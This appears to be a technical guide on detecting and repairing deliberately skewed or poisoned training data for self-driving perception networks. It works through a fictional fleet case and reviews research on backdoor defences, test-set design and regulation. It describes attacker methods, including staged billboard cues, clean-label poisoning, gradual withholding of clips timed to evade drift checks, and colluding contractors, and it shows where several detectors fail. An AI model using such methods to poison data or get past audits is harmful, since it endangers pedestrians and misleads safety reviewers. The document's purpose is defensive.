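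Checks on labels can also miss skewed collection, because every clip is consistent with its label. In *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2026) attacked a system that detects false safety messages between vehicles. They altered a tenth of the harmless messages in each compromised vehicle to look malicious, but kept the "harmless" label. The attack worked better as they compromised more vehicles, but a defence that looked for messages inconsistent with their labels kept the attack's success low. In *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Garg, Jönsson and colleagues (2024) found that common defences failed to stop a targeted attack on a model that predicts vehicles' paths.

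### Making the comparison fairer

The auditor can reduce differences between honest sources by comparing clips from the same kind of street at the same time of day. Suppose pedestrians appear in 40% of clips from city streets and 5% of clips from motorways. A car with 300 city clips and 100 motorway clips should have 125 clips with pedestrians, and a car with 100 city clips and 300 motorway clips should have 55. If the first car also delivers 55, the two cars' totals match, but the first is 70 pedestrian clips short. That shortfall is eight standard deviations if the clips are independent, but less than two if they are so correlated that 20 clips carry only as much information as one independent clip.

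This adjustment can also hide an attack. A driver who avoids city streets at night will look normal when compared only with other cars on motorways, so the auditor has to check separately whether the car drove where and when it should have. Very narrow comparisons may also leave too little data, because few other cars may have driven on the same street at the same hour.

Cars under common control should count as one source. Suppose pedestrians appear in 18% of the contractor's clips and 20% of clips from comparable cars. Each of the contractor's 25 cars is only one standard deviation below the others, which wouldn't stand out. Together the 25 cars have 10,000 clips, and the same shortfall is five standard deviations. But if clips are so correlated that 20 carry only as much information as one independent clip, the combined shortfall is 1.1 standard deviations, and the contractor could reduce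 the share of clips with pedestrians much further before anyone noticed.

Grouping also prevents the contractor from outvoting everyone else. Of the 40 cars that record wheelchair users at night, 25 belong to the contractor, so a median over those cars would follow the contractor's numbers, and a filter might reject the honest cars. The groups should reflect who can influence the data, so cars that share an owner, dispatcher or upload server may belong together. Identity records help to find these links, but they won't reveal that two companies have agreed to cooperate.

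If only the contractor drives in the city centre at night, grouping leaves nothing to compare it with. The company can fix this by sending independent cars on some of the same routes. Two cars will rarely see the same wheelchair user cross, so the auditor should compare how often each source records one. Suppose both sources drive the same number of hours on the same streets. If the independent cars record six separate encounters and the contractor's cars none, the probability of a result this one-sided by chance is 1 in 64. Partial omission takes longer to detect. If the contractor withholds half of its encounters, similarly strong evidence requires about 24 recorded encounters against the contractor's 12.

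### Retraining without one source

The auditor can also measure how each source affects the model. The company trains the model on all the data, then again with one source left out, and compares the two models on trusted test clips. If leaving out a source makes the model better at recognising pedestrians at night, that source's data were probably doing harm. Repeating this for every source shows which ones help or harm the model most.

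Leaving out a source and retraining is more useful against added clips than against missing ones. Suppose the contractor withholds all 150 of its clips of wheelchair users at night and replaces them with ordinary ones. Leaving the contractor out then reduces the dataset from 100,000 clips to 90,000, but the category still has only 50. Its log-odds rise by about 0.11, whereas the original omission lowered them by 1.39. Because the 150 clips are still missing, the retrained model will hardly improve.

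Honest sources can also have a large influence. If the contractor supplies most of the night driving, leaving it out will probably make the model worse at night, even if some of its clips are staged. The benefit of the good clips can outweigh the harm from the staged ones in the overall score. Scoring each subgroup separately helps, as does testing any cue the auditor already suspects.

Colluding sources are a bigger problem for an auditor who retrains the model with one source left out at a time. If two contractors both stage wheelchair users in front of the same billboard, the billboard still matches the label perfectly after either contractor's data is removed. A few examples can be enough to teach a false cue, so neither removal may change the model much. The auditor would have to leave out both contractors at once, and 226 sources make 25,425 possible pairs.

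Retraining a large driving model even once per source is expensive, so the company could start with about ten groups, based on contractor, city or upload route, and divide a group further only if leaving it out noticeably changes the model's performance. The company should also train the model on all the data several times with different random seeds, to measure how much results vary by chance. If two runs on identical data differ by two percentage points on wheelchair users at night, a two-point change after leaving out a contractor is little evidence that the contractor's data had an effect.

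## Testing the trained model for the effects of skew

Comparing trained models can miss the damage from skew if the test clips come from the same skewed collection. A test set of 10,000 clips from the fictional fleet's swapped dataset has only about 60 night clips with a pedestrian, so a network that missed every one would lose just 0.6 percentage points of its overall score. In a test set with honest proportions, it would lose 6 points. A network's reliance on a false cue is even harder to notice, because the cue still matches the label in the skewed test clips and raises the score.

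A defender needs an independent test set. They can then measure the network's performance on each safety-critical subgroup, swap cues it may rely on, compare it with a network trained on trusted data, and trace its failures back to training clips. The evidence about test sets comes from real driving data, but the main cue-swap result comes from a simulator. Researchers have tested most backdoor defences on faces or ordinary photos, and apparently never on a deliberately skewed driving dataset.

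### Building an independent test set

A test set can overstate a model's accuracy, even when nobody has tampered with it, if it repeats places from the training set. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) found that over 80% of the validation and test samples in nuScenes, and over 40% in Argoverse 2, lay within five metres of a training sample. When the training and test places were separated, the accuracy of some mapping models fell by more than 45 points out of 100.

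Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, found the same problem in NAVSIMv1, a standard benchmark for end-to-end driving, where 89.6% of test scenes lie within four metres of a training scene. Deleting those scenes would have left very few, so they instead assigned whole areas to training, validation or testing, with all four cities in each set, which reduced the overlap to 0.2%.

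They then trained several planners on the original split and again on the new one. When each version was tested on its own split, the scores of the three planners with sensors differed by only 0.3 to 2.1 points out of 100. A fourth planner, which has no sensors and uses only the car's own motion, seemed to improve by 2.3 points because the two tests contained different scenes. On the same 7,941 scenes, which neither version had trained on, the planners with sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower after training on the new split, and the one without sensors scored 1.5 points lower. Comparing two models therefore requires testing them on identical clips.

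DiffusionDrive, the planner with the largest loss, had a gap of 6.9 points where an original training drive had passed the same place and only 0.7 elsewhere. Most of the gap came from complete failures. The share of scenes in which DiffusionDrive scored zero rose from 5.4% to 10.6%, while its average on the other scenes fell by 1.4 points. Counting zero scores would show this more clearly than an average does.

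Using separate streets for training and testing doesn't protect against a hostile source that recorded both sets of clips, because a contractor could stage the same billboards in both. For the fictional fleet, the safest test clips would come from trusted cars driving randomly drawn routes on streets absent from the training data. The people who select the training data should not see these test clips, just as they should not see the audit's reference clips.

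The test set doesn't have to match the proportions of real driving. Abbaspour and colleagues describe test subsets that cover the different conditions in the operational design domain. A tester can include extra clips of rare subgroups, score each subgroup separately, and weight the results by real frequencies if anyone needs an overall figure.

### How many encounters are enough?

Suppose the network detects the wheelchair user in every one of n independent encounters. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of a perfect result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is the one that solves

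(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For more than about 20 encounters, the solution is close to 3/n.

| Independent encounters, all successful | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An unskewed 10% test split of the fictional dataset would contain 20 clips of wheelchair users at night. If the network passed all 20, its failure rate could still be as high as 14%. If the clips all showed one person at one crossing and counted as a single observation, the failure rate could be as high as 95%, and the company would have learned almost nothing from the test.

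The company would need about 150,000 clips from random drives, more than its whole training set, to get 300 of this category. That is 833 hours of recording, or 33 hours for each of 25 trusted cars, and it would take longer if the cars kept meeting the same people. One failure among the 300 would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%. The company could also pay volunteers to cross a closed road, but 300 crossings by the same two people would not be 300 independent trials.

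Finding serious damage takes far fewer encounters than proving that a network is safe. When two networks are tested on the same clips, only the clips on which they disagree help show which is better. Suppose the suspect network misses five wheelchair users that a trusted network detects, and the trusted network misses none that the suspect detects. If the networks were equally good, the chance that all five disagreements would go against the suspect network would be 1 in 32. The earlier bell-curve example, in which the share of distant figures missed at night rose from 42% to 60%, would produce about five such disagreements in 30 independent encounters.

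The trusted network must be trained on trusted data, which are scarce. A network trained on 10,000 trusted clips would probably do worse than one trained on all 100,000 clips, even if the larger dataset were skewed. It is fairer to compare the trusted network with one trained on 10,000 clips drawn at random from the suspect dataset. The company should repeat both training runs with several random seeds, as when leaving out a source.

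A few drives can also distort the comparison. In Poh and colleagues' tests at places where no original training drive had passed, one planner scored 2.8 points *better* after training on the new split. The advantage almost disappeared when they excluded about ten drives by one vehicle. They calculated their margins of error by resampling whole drives instead of single scenes, since scenes from the same drive are correlated.

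### Swapping the cue

A poor score on a subgroup shows that something is wrong but not what the network is relying on. To find out, the tester changes a suspected cue and leaves the object unchanged. In the traffic-light case, the tester shows the network the same green light with different pictures on the billboard.

The earlier log-evidence calculation, with its 95% for reading the light and 99% for the billboard's agreement, predicts these answers:

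| Beside a green light | Probability of "green" if the network uses the billboard | If it ignores the billboard |
|---|---|---|
| Dog, which went with green in training | 99.97% | 95% |
| No billboard | 95% | 95% |
| Cat, which went with red in training | 16% | 95% |

Removing the billboard hardly changes the network's output, because the light is enough on its own. A tester who only removed objects would conclude that the billboard didn't matter. Swapping the picture on the billboard makes it conflict with the light, and the network's output then shows which one it follows.

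The swap needs a control, because a billboard might disrupt any network's output or hide part of the scene. Patel and colleagues ruled this out with their network retrained on clean data. The tester should also record which wrong outputs the network gives. A network that relies on the billboard will mostly output "red" beside the cat, whereas one that the billboard only disrupts should also output "yellow".

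This test requires somebody to suspect the billboard first. The choice of picture doesn't narrow the search, because Patel and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the attack with other pictures. In those repeats, accuracy fell to 64% when they poisoned 18 of the 37 lights. The distribution audit and the object-deletion test by Guo and colleagues can both supply candidates. If the tester edits images to make the swap, the editing might confuse the network, so they should also make the same kind of edit to something harmless, such as a shop sign, for comparison.

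The tester can also do the reverse and hide the object while leaving its surroundings in view. Poh and colleagues ran a similar test on real driving data, checking how well DiffusionDrive mapped parts of the road that its sensors could not see. On a scale from 0 to 1, its predicted lane centre lines overlapped the true ones by 0.324 where they were visible and by 0.354 where they were hidden. After training on places separate from the test locations, the figures were 0.129 and 0.097. The original model had evidently memorised much of the road layout.

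### What a simulator can and can't add

Simulators work very well for cue swaps because they can hold the light, weather and traffic fixed while the picture changes. They can also produce scenes that are too rare or dangerous to collect. Abbaspour and colleagues mention Adver-City, which uses the CARLA simulator to recreate dangerous road layouts from real accident reports and adds glare and heavy fog.

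Simulated tests are much less useful for bounding a failure rate. If a network passes 3,000 simulated crossings, the 0.1% upper limit on its failure rate applies only to the kind of crossing the simulator generates. If the simulator has four wheelchair models, the tester learns very little about how the network would respond to a fifth. Some companies now generate scenes with world models, networks that learn from recordings how traffic looks and moves. A world model trained on the same skewed recordings could well have the same gap as the driving model.

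Simulated and recorded scenes can also lead to different conclusions. Poh and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers removed Pittsburgh from the training data, saw no drop on a benchmark that includes re-rendered scenes, and concluded that memorised locations were unlikely to explain driving performance. When Poh and colleagues removed Pittsburgh and tested on recorded scenes, two planners lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in the other cities. They also used different planners, so the re-rendering may not fully explain the different results.

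Results for physical triggers are mixed as well. Wenger and colleagues found that face-recognition networks trained on photos with digitally added sunglasses or bandanas also responded when people wore real ones. But for object detectors, *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) reports that synthetic triggers transfer poorly to the physical world and that data poisoning alone is unreliable. A failure in simulation is therefore a good reason to test on the road, but a pass is only weak reassurance.

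### Can anyone tell a planted cue from a natural one?

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that nobody can distinguish a planted backdoor from a naturally occurring feature of the data without assumptions about the data or the attack. In one demonstration, they pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet photos of cats and kept the correct labels. The trained network then leaned towards "cat" whenever a hat appeared. In another, they left the training data unchanged. ImageNet already teaches networks to associate tennis balls strongly with the label "tennis ball", so adding a ball to a photo of something else was enough to change the network's answer.

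The tennis ball works like a backdoor trigger, but nobody planted it. An algorithm that sees only the images and labels has no basis for flagging the hats but not the tennis ball. Every defence must therefore assume something, such as that poisoned examples form a separate cluster inside the network or that the trigger is small. An attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the *strongest* feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the network's average output on examples with a certain feature, such as a hat, when exactly k training examples contain it. For images with a trigger, the output measures how firmly the network gives the attacker's answer. The strength of the feature is the effect of one more example:

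strength at k = g(k + 1) − g(k)

An effective trigger must be strong at some value of k, because it has no effect on the network's output when k is zero and determines that output at the final value. If a natural feature is stronger, it would make a better trigger, and they see no reason to build a defence that picks the weaker one.

To measure strength without knowing the feature, they trained 100,000 small networks for each attack, usually on random halves of CIFAR-10. From the results they estimated how much each training image affects the output on every other image:

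output on image z ≈ sum of the effects on z of all the images in the training set

A search algorithm then looks for groups of images that strongly reinforce one another. It scores each image by how often it appears in such groups, and the defender removes the highest-scoring 10% or 20%.

This worked well in eight test settings, some with false labels and some with correct ones. The defence raised the networks' accuracy on images with the trigger from between 11% and 76% to between 83% and 85%, and lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. But an older and much simpler method did slightly better in six of the eight settings. The new detector did clearly better only in the last setting, a clean-label attack on 10% of the data, where it restored accuracy to 85%, compared with 71% for the older method.

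The assumption that poisoned examples carry the strongest feature in the data may not hold for skewed collection. An attacker who only omits clips leaves no poisoned examples to flag. If pedestrians are rare in the night clips, the cue is darkness, which appears in 30,000 genuine clips and may well be weaker than dozens of useful features. The strongest feature in driving data might be brake lights on the car ahead, and removing those clips would harm the model.

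A very common cue can also look weak. In one setting with 5% of the images poisoned, the detector's measure of strength barely separated poisoned images from clean ones. Half of the poisoned images were enough for the model to learn the backdoor completely, so adding one more made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the data instead of 50% solved the problem. The billboards would probably cause the same problem, because when they stood at all 37 lights, the cue appeared in all 37,200 training images.

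The argument weakens the cue-swap test less, because that test relies on knowledge from outside the dataset. Billboards do not control traffic lights, so a tester can declare a network unsafe if it responds to billboards as though they did, without knowing whether anyone planted the cue.

### How backdoor defences have fared

In the face-recognition study by Wenger and colleagues, standard defences did badly against attacks that used ordinary objects as triggers, even though the heavy poisoning and false labels should have made the attack easier to detect. The ranges below cover six objects, including sunglasses, a bandana and stickers.

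| Defence | How it works | What it caught | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Searches for a small change that turns any photo into one identity | 0–60% of backdoored networks | Most networks stayed below the alarm level |
| Activation Clustering | Looks for training photos that activate unusual neurons | 41–54% of poisoned photos | Photos with and without the object activated many of the same neurons |
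| Spectral Signatures | Looks for statistical outliers inside the network | 41–45% of poisoned photos | Removing them lowered the attack's success by less than 2% |
| STRIP | Blends each new photo with others and checks whether the answer stays fixed | 11–41% of photos with the object | Blending made the object hard to see |

Activation Clustering also wrongly flagged 58% to 74% of the clean photos. Wenger and colleagues suggest that real objects, unlike digital patterns, already resemble things in clean photos. That explanation would apply at least as strongly to genuine driving scenes.

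Abbasi and colleagues point out that defences for classifiers don't automatically work on object detectors, which have to find many objects in one image. A few defences designed for detectors have appeared since 2025.

*Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that checks each image while the detector is running. The method blends different backgrounds into the image, on the principle that a detector's confidence in a real object varies with the scene but its confidence in a trigger hardly does. It also pastes a stop sign at various points to find places where detection suddenly fails. On synthetic traffic-sign images, the method ranked an image with a trigger above a clean one 91% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

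The attack most like skewed collection in these tests used two natural objects together as the trigger, such as a person and an umbrella. The check scored only 75% to 85% against it, depending on the dataset and detector. Zhang and colleagues also found that real stop signs behave like triggers, because detectors recognise them confidently against any background, so they had to add a filter to exclude them. When the attacker trained the detector specifically to evade the check, the score fell to about 60%, though the attack also became less reliable.

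Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, test a trained detector with a method called DistScan. It runs the detector on clean images and counts how often each class is predicted, before duplicate detections are removed. It flags the detector if these frequencies differ too much from those in the training data. In tests on 288 detectors, its accuracy averaged 97%, with the threshold chosen to give the best results on those same detectors. ODSCAN, an older scanner that tries to reconstruct the trigger, found none of the backdoored detectors.

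DistScan would probably miss skewed collection entirely because its reference is the training frequencies, which the attacker has changed. A detector that has accurately learned a dataset with too few wheelchair users will match that dataset's frequencies.

In *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) retrain a suspect object detector on a small clean dataset without first checking it for a backdoor. They alter objects in the clean images so that the detector misclassifies or overlooks them, then train it to recognise them anyway. On traffic signs, retraining with 100 clean images lowered the attack's typical success rate to 4%, compared with 65% for the best standard method. The retraining targets triggers attached to objects, and it can't teach the detector about a category missing from both the original training data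 and the clean images.

### Tracing a failure back to training clips

Once the tester has found a failure, they need to know which clips caused it. The common shortcut is an influence function, which estimates, without retraining, how the model's answer would change if a given clip were removed from the training data. The tester ranks all the clips by influence and inspects those at the top.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, prove that this can pick the wrong clips even in linear regression, where the mathematics is simplest. The ranking treats the influence of a group as the sum of its members' influences. But if a dataset contains c identical copies of an example, then

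effect of removing all copies / effect of removing one = c × (1 − h) / (1 − c × h)

where h is the leverage of one copy, a number between 0 and 1 that measures its pull on the fit. Suppose the contractor stages 30 nearly identical clips at one crossing, each with a leverage of 0.03. Removing all 30 then changes the answer 291 times as much as removing one. Each clip looks nearly harmless on its own, because the other 29 still teach the same thing, so all 30 could end up far down the list.

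Influences can also cancel, so removing the two clips with the largest individual effects may change the answer less than removing just one of them. Hu and colleagues got better results by removing the top clip, recalculating all the scores and repeating. This helped with both neural networks and linear regression, but it takes more computation.

The method used by Khaddaj and colleagues captures the combined effect of groups of training images, and it ranked a poisoned image above a clean one between 74% and 96% of the time, depending on the attack. But it requires training 100,000 networks. If a cluster takes ten days to train a driving model once, it would take about 2,700 years to do so 100,000 times.

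A carmaker would do better to trace failures to groups of clips from the start. The tester can use the embedding of a failed test clip to find the most similar training clips, then sort them by source, crossing and date. If 30 of the 40 nearest clips come from one contractor at one crossing, the carmaker can retrain without that group and see whether the failure goes away.

If the training data omits wheelchair users at night and the network misses one, a search for the nearest training clips might return shopping trolleys and bicycles. These clips are genuine and correctly labelled, so removing them would achieve nothing. The relevant evidence is how far they are from the missed case, and whether the same search works normally for wheelchair users by day. To confirm the omission, the company has to add trusted clips of wheelchair users at night, retrain, and check whether the network now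 detects them in test clips from other streets.

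## Deciding whether a skew is deliberate, and repairing it

Adding trusted clips and retraining can confirm that an omission made a network fail, but this takes time and doesn't explain why the clips were missing. The faulty network may be driving cars in the meantime, so the company needs a sequence of steps to follow after an alarm in which no safety measure depends on first identifying a culprit.

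1. Preserve the records. Copy the logs, rejected clips, training manifests and saved networks to storage that no suspect can reach, and stop automatic deletion. Do this before questioning anyone.
2. Estimate the effect on safety by testing the deployed network on trusted clips of the affected subgroup.
3. If the effect is serious, restrict the function, for example by keeping automated driving out of city centres after dark.
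4. Look for the cause, starting with the ordinary ones.
5. Repair the dataset and retrain.
6. Retest on trusted clips that played no part in the repair, and only then lift the restriction.

A small rise in missed detections can matter a great deal. In the fictional fleet's random drives, 0.2% of the 20-second clips show a wheelchair user at night, so a thousand hours of driving, or 180,000 clips, would include about 360 such encounters. If the share that the network misses rises by ten percentage points, it would miss about 36 more. Few of those misses would end in a collision, but the person crossing is in the same danger whether a contractor deleted the clips or a camera failed.

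The restriction should depend on the test in step 2 rather than on the audit alarm. An audit with hundreds of tests will produce some false alarms, and a company that stopped its cars after each alarm would soon start ignoring the alarms. Stopping the cars each time would also let an attacker easily disrupt the service by skewing something harmless but conspicuous.

### Accident or attack?

The size of a shortfall is poor evidence of intent, because an idle fleet and a dishonest contractor can both leave a dataset 150 clips short. Evidence suggests intent only if an attack would be more likely than an accident to produce it. The auditor multiplies the starting odds of an attack by the ratio of those two probabilities, as with the network's scores.

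Suppose one alarm in 50 comes from an attack, so the odds start at 1 to 49. The auditor then finds gaps in the contractor's clip numbers, mostly at city crossings after dark. If half of all attacks would leave such a pattern but only one in 200 accidental skews would, the evidence multiplies the odds by 100, and the probability of an attack rises from 2% to 67%. If only one alarm in 500 came from an attack, the same gaps would raise the probability to only 17%. Nobody can say which starting figure is right, because there are no confirmed attacks from which to estimate it.

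The auditor can be more confident about ordinary causes, because each of them should leave other traces.

| Ordinary cause | What else should have changed | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Season | Comparable cars in the same city, and the same months of earlier years | Only one source changed |
| Roadworks | Every kind of clip from the affected streets | Cars kept passing the crossing, and only one kind of clip is missing |
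| Changed selection rule | The rule's version in the log, and what it keeps when rerun on old recordings | Both versions keep the same clips |
| Broken camera | All of that car's night clips | The camera recorded other pedestrians clearly on the same nights |
| Fewer night shifts, to save money | Shift records and odometer readings | The cars drove their usual hours |

An attacker can also blame a deliberate skew on an ordinary event that really happened. If roadworks close one crossing, a contractor might withhold clips of three others and blame the roadworks for the missing clips at all four. The auditor should therefore check how much of the shortfall an explanation accounts for, as well as whether it is true.

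A contractor who cancels night shifts to save money skews the data deliberately but doesn't intend to change the trained network, so this isn't data poisoning. It may still be a breach of contract, and the dataset needs the same repair as a poisoned one.

### Why the speed of a change is weak evidence

In their May 2025 guidance, the NSA and partner agencies suggest using the speed of a performance change to distinguish an attack from data drift, the natural movement of input data away from what the model learned. They consider a slow change more likely to be drift and an abrupt, dramatic one more likely to be an attack, because attackers often want a large effect quickly.

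The test suits an intruder with a stolen password, who has to act before the company locks them out. It doesn't suit a contractor with a three-year agreement. Suppose that the fictional fleet should record ten separate encounters with wheelchair users at night each month, and that the contractor withholds enough of them to cut the fleet's total by a tenth every month. On average, the auditor would see this:

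| Month | Encounters recorded | Drop from the previous month | Total shortfall so far | Shortfall in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 6.6 | 0.7 | 9.0 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 4.3 | 0.5 | 28.7 | 3.2 |
| 12 | 2.8 | 0.3 | 55.4 | 5.1 |

The monthly drop never exceeds one encounter, so anyone who compares each month with the one before will see only drift. By the end of the year, the fleet has lost 72% of its monthly encounters. An auditor who compares the running total with a fixed reference, adjusted for the season, would notice around the eighth month. An auditor who updated the reference from recent data would miss the decline, because the reference would fall along with the data.

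The test can also cast suspicion on innocent people. The agencies' examples of drift include a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres and a company reorganisation after a merger, and both could happen overnight. A new selection rule or a bridge closure could be just as sudden.

Retraining makes it even harder to tell deliberate skew from accidental skew. According to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, regulated safety systems in cars don't learn continuously on the road. Retraining creates a new version, which the manufacturer must validate before release. A year of gradual skew could therefore reach the road in one update and look like a sudden change in the car's behaviour.

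An abrupt change helps investigators because they can date it, which narrows down the log entries they need to read. The speed of a change can help them decide where to look first, but they shouldn't use it to rule anyone out.

### What each repair can restore

Nobody seems to have compared repairs on a deliberately skewed driving dataset, so the comparison below is based on arithmetic and on how each repair works.

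| Repair | What it can restore | What it can't restore |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantining a source | A dataset without that source's staged or surplus clips | Clips that the source withheld |
| Collecting afresh | Missing categories and lost variety | Past seasons and events |
| Reweighting | Frequencies and combinations | Variety, or a category with no clips |
| Adding synthetic scenes | Known objects in new places, light and combinations | Whatever the simulator or generator lacks |
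| Retraining from a clean checkpoint | A network that never learned from the skewed data | Anything, if the skew was there from the start |

Quarantine means setting a source's clips aside without deleting them, since they are evidence and may turn out to have been collected honestly. Quarantine, like retraining without the source, helps more against staged scenes than against omission.

Reweighting changes how much each clip counts in training:

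weight = reference frequency / training frequency

In the fictional fleet's swapped clips, night clips with pedestrians fell from 6% of the data to 0.6%, so each gets a weight of 10. The other weights are 0.82 for night clips without pedestrians, 0.72 for day clips with them and 1.11 for day clips without them. Multiplying each group's share by its weight restores the original proportions, and darkness no longer helps predict whether a pedestrian is present.

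Reweighting doesn't recover what the missing clips contained. Suppose 100 of the 200 clips of wheelchair users at night remain. Doubling their weight restores the category's frequency to 0.2%, but the network still trains on only the wheelchairs, coats and crossings in those 100 clips. If the clips are independent, an average over 100 of them varies by chance about 1.4 times as much as an average over 200, and doubling every weight doesn't change that ratio. If no clips remain, the rule divides by zero.

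A large network may also fit its training clips so well that they produce almost no error, and the weights then have little effect because they multiply that error. Weights can magnify the influence of staged clips as well as genuine ones, so the company should quarantine suspect sources before calculating the weights.

Collecting new data is the only repair that reliably supplies scenes nobody recorded. Abbaspour and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Bogdoll and colleagues, which concludes that capturing unusual events takes dedicated collection. At the rate seen on the random drives, collecting 150 clips of wheelchair users at night would take about 417 hours of recording. It would take about 56 hours on night shifts in the city centre, where the contractor's cars met wheelchair users in 1.5% of clips. These targeted clips are fine for training, but the frequencies in the reference should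 still come from random routes.

The agencies recommend adding more good data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples, and note that this helps only if there are few poisoned examples. For skewed collection, the content of the new data matters more than the amount. Ordinary clips don't weaken a perfect cue like the billboards, but a simulator or image editor can easily produce clips in which the billboard doesn't match the light.

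A checkpoint is a saved copy of the network from an earlier stage of training. Going back to one removes whatever the network learned afterwards, good or bad, so the company then has to retrain it on repaired data. If it retrains on a sample of its old, unrepaired clips, the skew returns. The company also has to know when the skew began so that it can choose a checkpoint from before then, which is a practical reason to keep dated training manifests.

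### Can generated data clean a dataset?

Generated data looks attractive as a repair because it costs little. Some researchers have also suggested that generating new examples cleans a poisoned dataset, because a generator mostly reproduces common features, which are normally harmless.

Lazrag and colleagues tested this on 3D point clouds, the kind of data that lidar produces. They trained a classifier to distinguish two classes of object, with 1,500 files of each. To poison a file of the target class, they deleted half of its points at random and kept the correct label. They trained the classifier either directly on these files or on shapes produced by a generative network that had been trained on them.

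The figures below show how many more target objects the classifier missed after poisoning, as a share of all 600 test objects, averaged over repeated runs.

| Poisoning rate | Trained on the original files | Trained on generated shapes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| 20% | 2.8% | 12% |
| 40% | 5.8% | 17.6% |

Only 300 of the test objects belonged to the target class. At the highest poisoning rate, the classifier missed an additional 35% of them after training on generated shapes, compared with 12% without the generator. Lazrag and colleagues suggest that the generator reinforced features that the poisoned and clean shapes shared.

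The experiment used a single generator and an attack that damaged the shapes of objects from ModelNet, a library of computer-designed models. It therefore didn't test skewed collection, or lidar recordings of streets. Earlier studies that found a cleaning effect mostly used 2D images and lower poisoning rates, and one of them checked the data before generating from it. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that generated data are clean. Like a world model, a generator trained on skewed clips could pass on the skew, so the scenes should come from a simulator or a generator that never used the suspect data. The repaired network still has to pass a test on real clips.

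### Legal duties in late 2026

The UN prepared two parallel sets of rules on automated driving in 2026, and neither is binding worldwide. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft UN Regulation 185 on 30 July. It will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object. Global Technical Regulation 26 belongs to a separate agreement that includes the US. Each country decides through its own process how much of that regulation to adopt, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

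According to UN News (2026), manufacturers will need an audited safety management system for the driving system's whole life, credible test environments, continuous monitoring and reporting of performance on the road, and a data recorder in the car. The central document is the safety case, which the law firm Sidley's summary, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. According to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, the rules rely more on these elements than on strict pass-or-fail tests. So a manufacturer could include provenance records and distribution audits in its argument, but an assessor who doesn't ask where the test clips came from could accept a safety case with the same gap as the training data.

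A UN working group is drafting more specific guidance on AI in vehicles and has asked for until June 2027 to deliver it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group status report to WP.29*. The group's April 2026 catalogue of 23 AI risks in vehicles, summarised on GlobalAutoRegs, includes data poisoning and distribution shift. ISO/PAS 8800 covers datasets directly, but it is a voluntary specification.

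UN Regulation 155 requires vehicle manufacturers to run a cybersecurity management system. Breaking into a clip store is clearly a cybersecurity matter, but a contractor who avoids certain streets is a harder case because nobody has broken into anything. In September 2026 the group responsible for the regulation was working on vehicles built in several stages, approval authorities, component approvals and software identification, according to GlobalAutoRegs. None of these concerns training data. Regulation 156 governs software updates, so manufacturers have to release a repaired network as a controlled update.

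The EU's AI Act affects cars only indirectly. It requires high-risk systems to have representative training data and protection against data poisoning, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, confirms that only a few of the Act's articles apply to products such as type-approved vehicles, and the data requirements are not among them. The European Commission's *Article 109*, on general vehicle safety, and *Article 107*, on type approval, require the Commission to take those requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules about AI safety components. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* shows that the August 2028 deadline for AI in regulated products applies to a list that doesn't include cars. The EU's existing type-approval rules for automated driving, on EUR-Lex, do provide for a safety management system and for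 reports to the authorities on how vehicles perform in use.

In the US, manufacturers report crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. In March, NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) began the process of extending this scheme, and NHTSA later asked for three more years with lighter requirements focused on safety-critical information. On 30 July 2026, China published a mandatory standard for automated driving that will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027.

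Under these reporting duties, regulators should learn of a dangerous failure on the road, but they may not learn of a skew that a company finds and repairs before release. If they don't, other companies will learn nothing from it.

### A decision record for the fictional fleet

The company records each finding and decision the same day, so that what it learns later doesn't affect the record. In this example, the 100,000 clips include 50 of wheelchair users at night, from 25 encounters. The 10,000 clips from random drives include 20 such clips, from ten encounters.

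| Day | Finding | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Chance would produce so large a difference about once in 1,200 audits. The auditor had set a limit of one in 100 for this category in advance. | Open an inquiry. Copy all logs, rejected clips, manifests and saved networks. |
| 2 | On trusted clips, the deployed network misses 9 of 30 wheelchair users at night and 1 of 30 by day. | Stop automated driving in built-up areas after dark. Check the reporting duties in each market. |
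| 5 | The random drives covered the same weeks and districts. No roads were closed. Old and new selection rules keep the same clips. | Rule out season, roadworks and selection. |
| 9 | The contractor's 25 cars delivered none of the 50 clips, though their cameras recorded other night pedestrians normally. Their clip numbers have 251 gaps, against about 100 expected, and 147 of the gaps are near city crossings after dark. | Treat the clips as deleted after recording. Quarantine the contractor's 10,000 clips and ask for the storage drives from its cars. |
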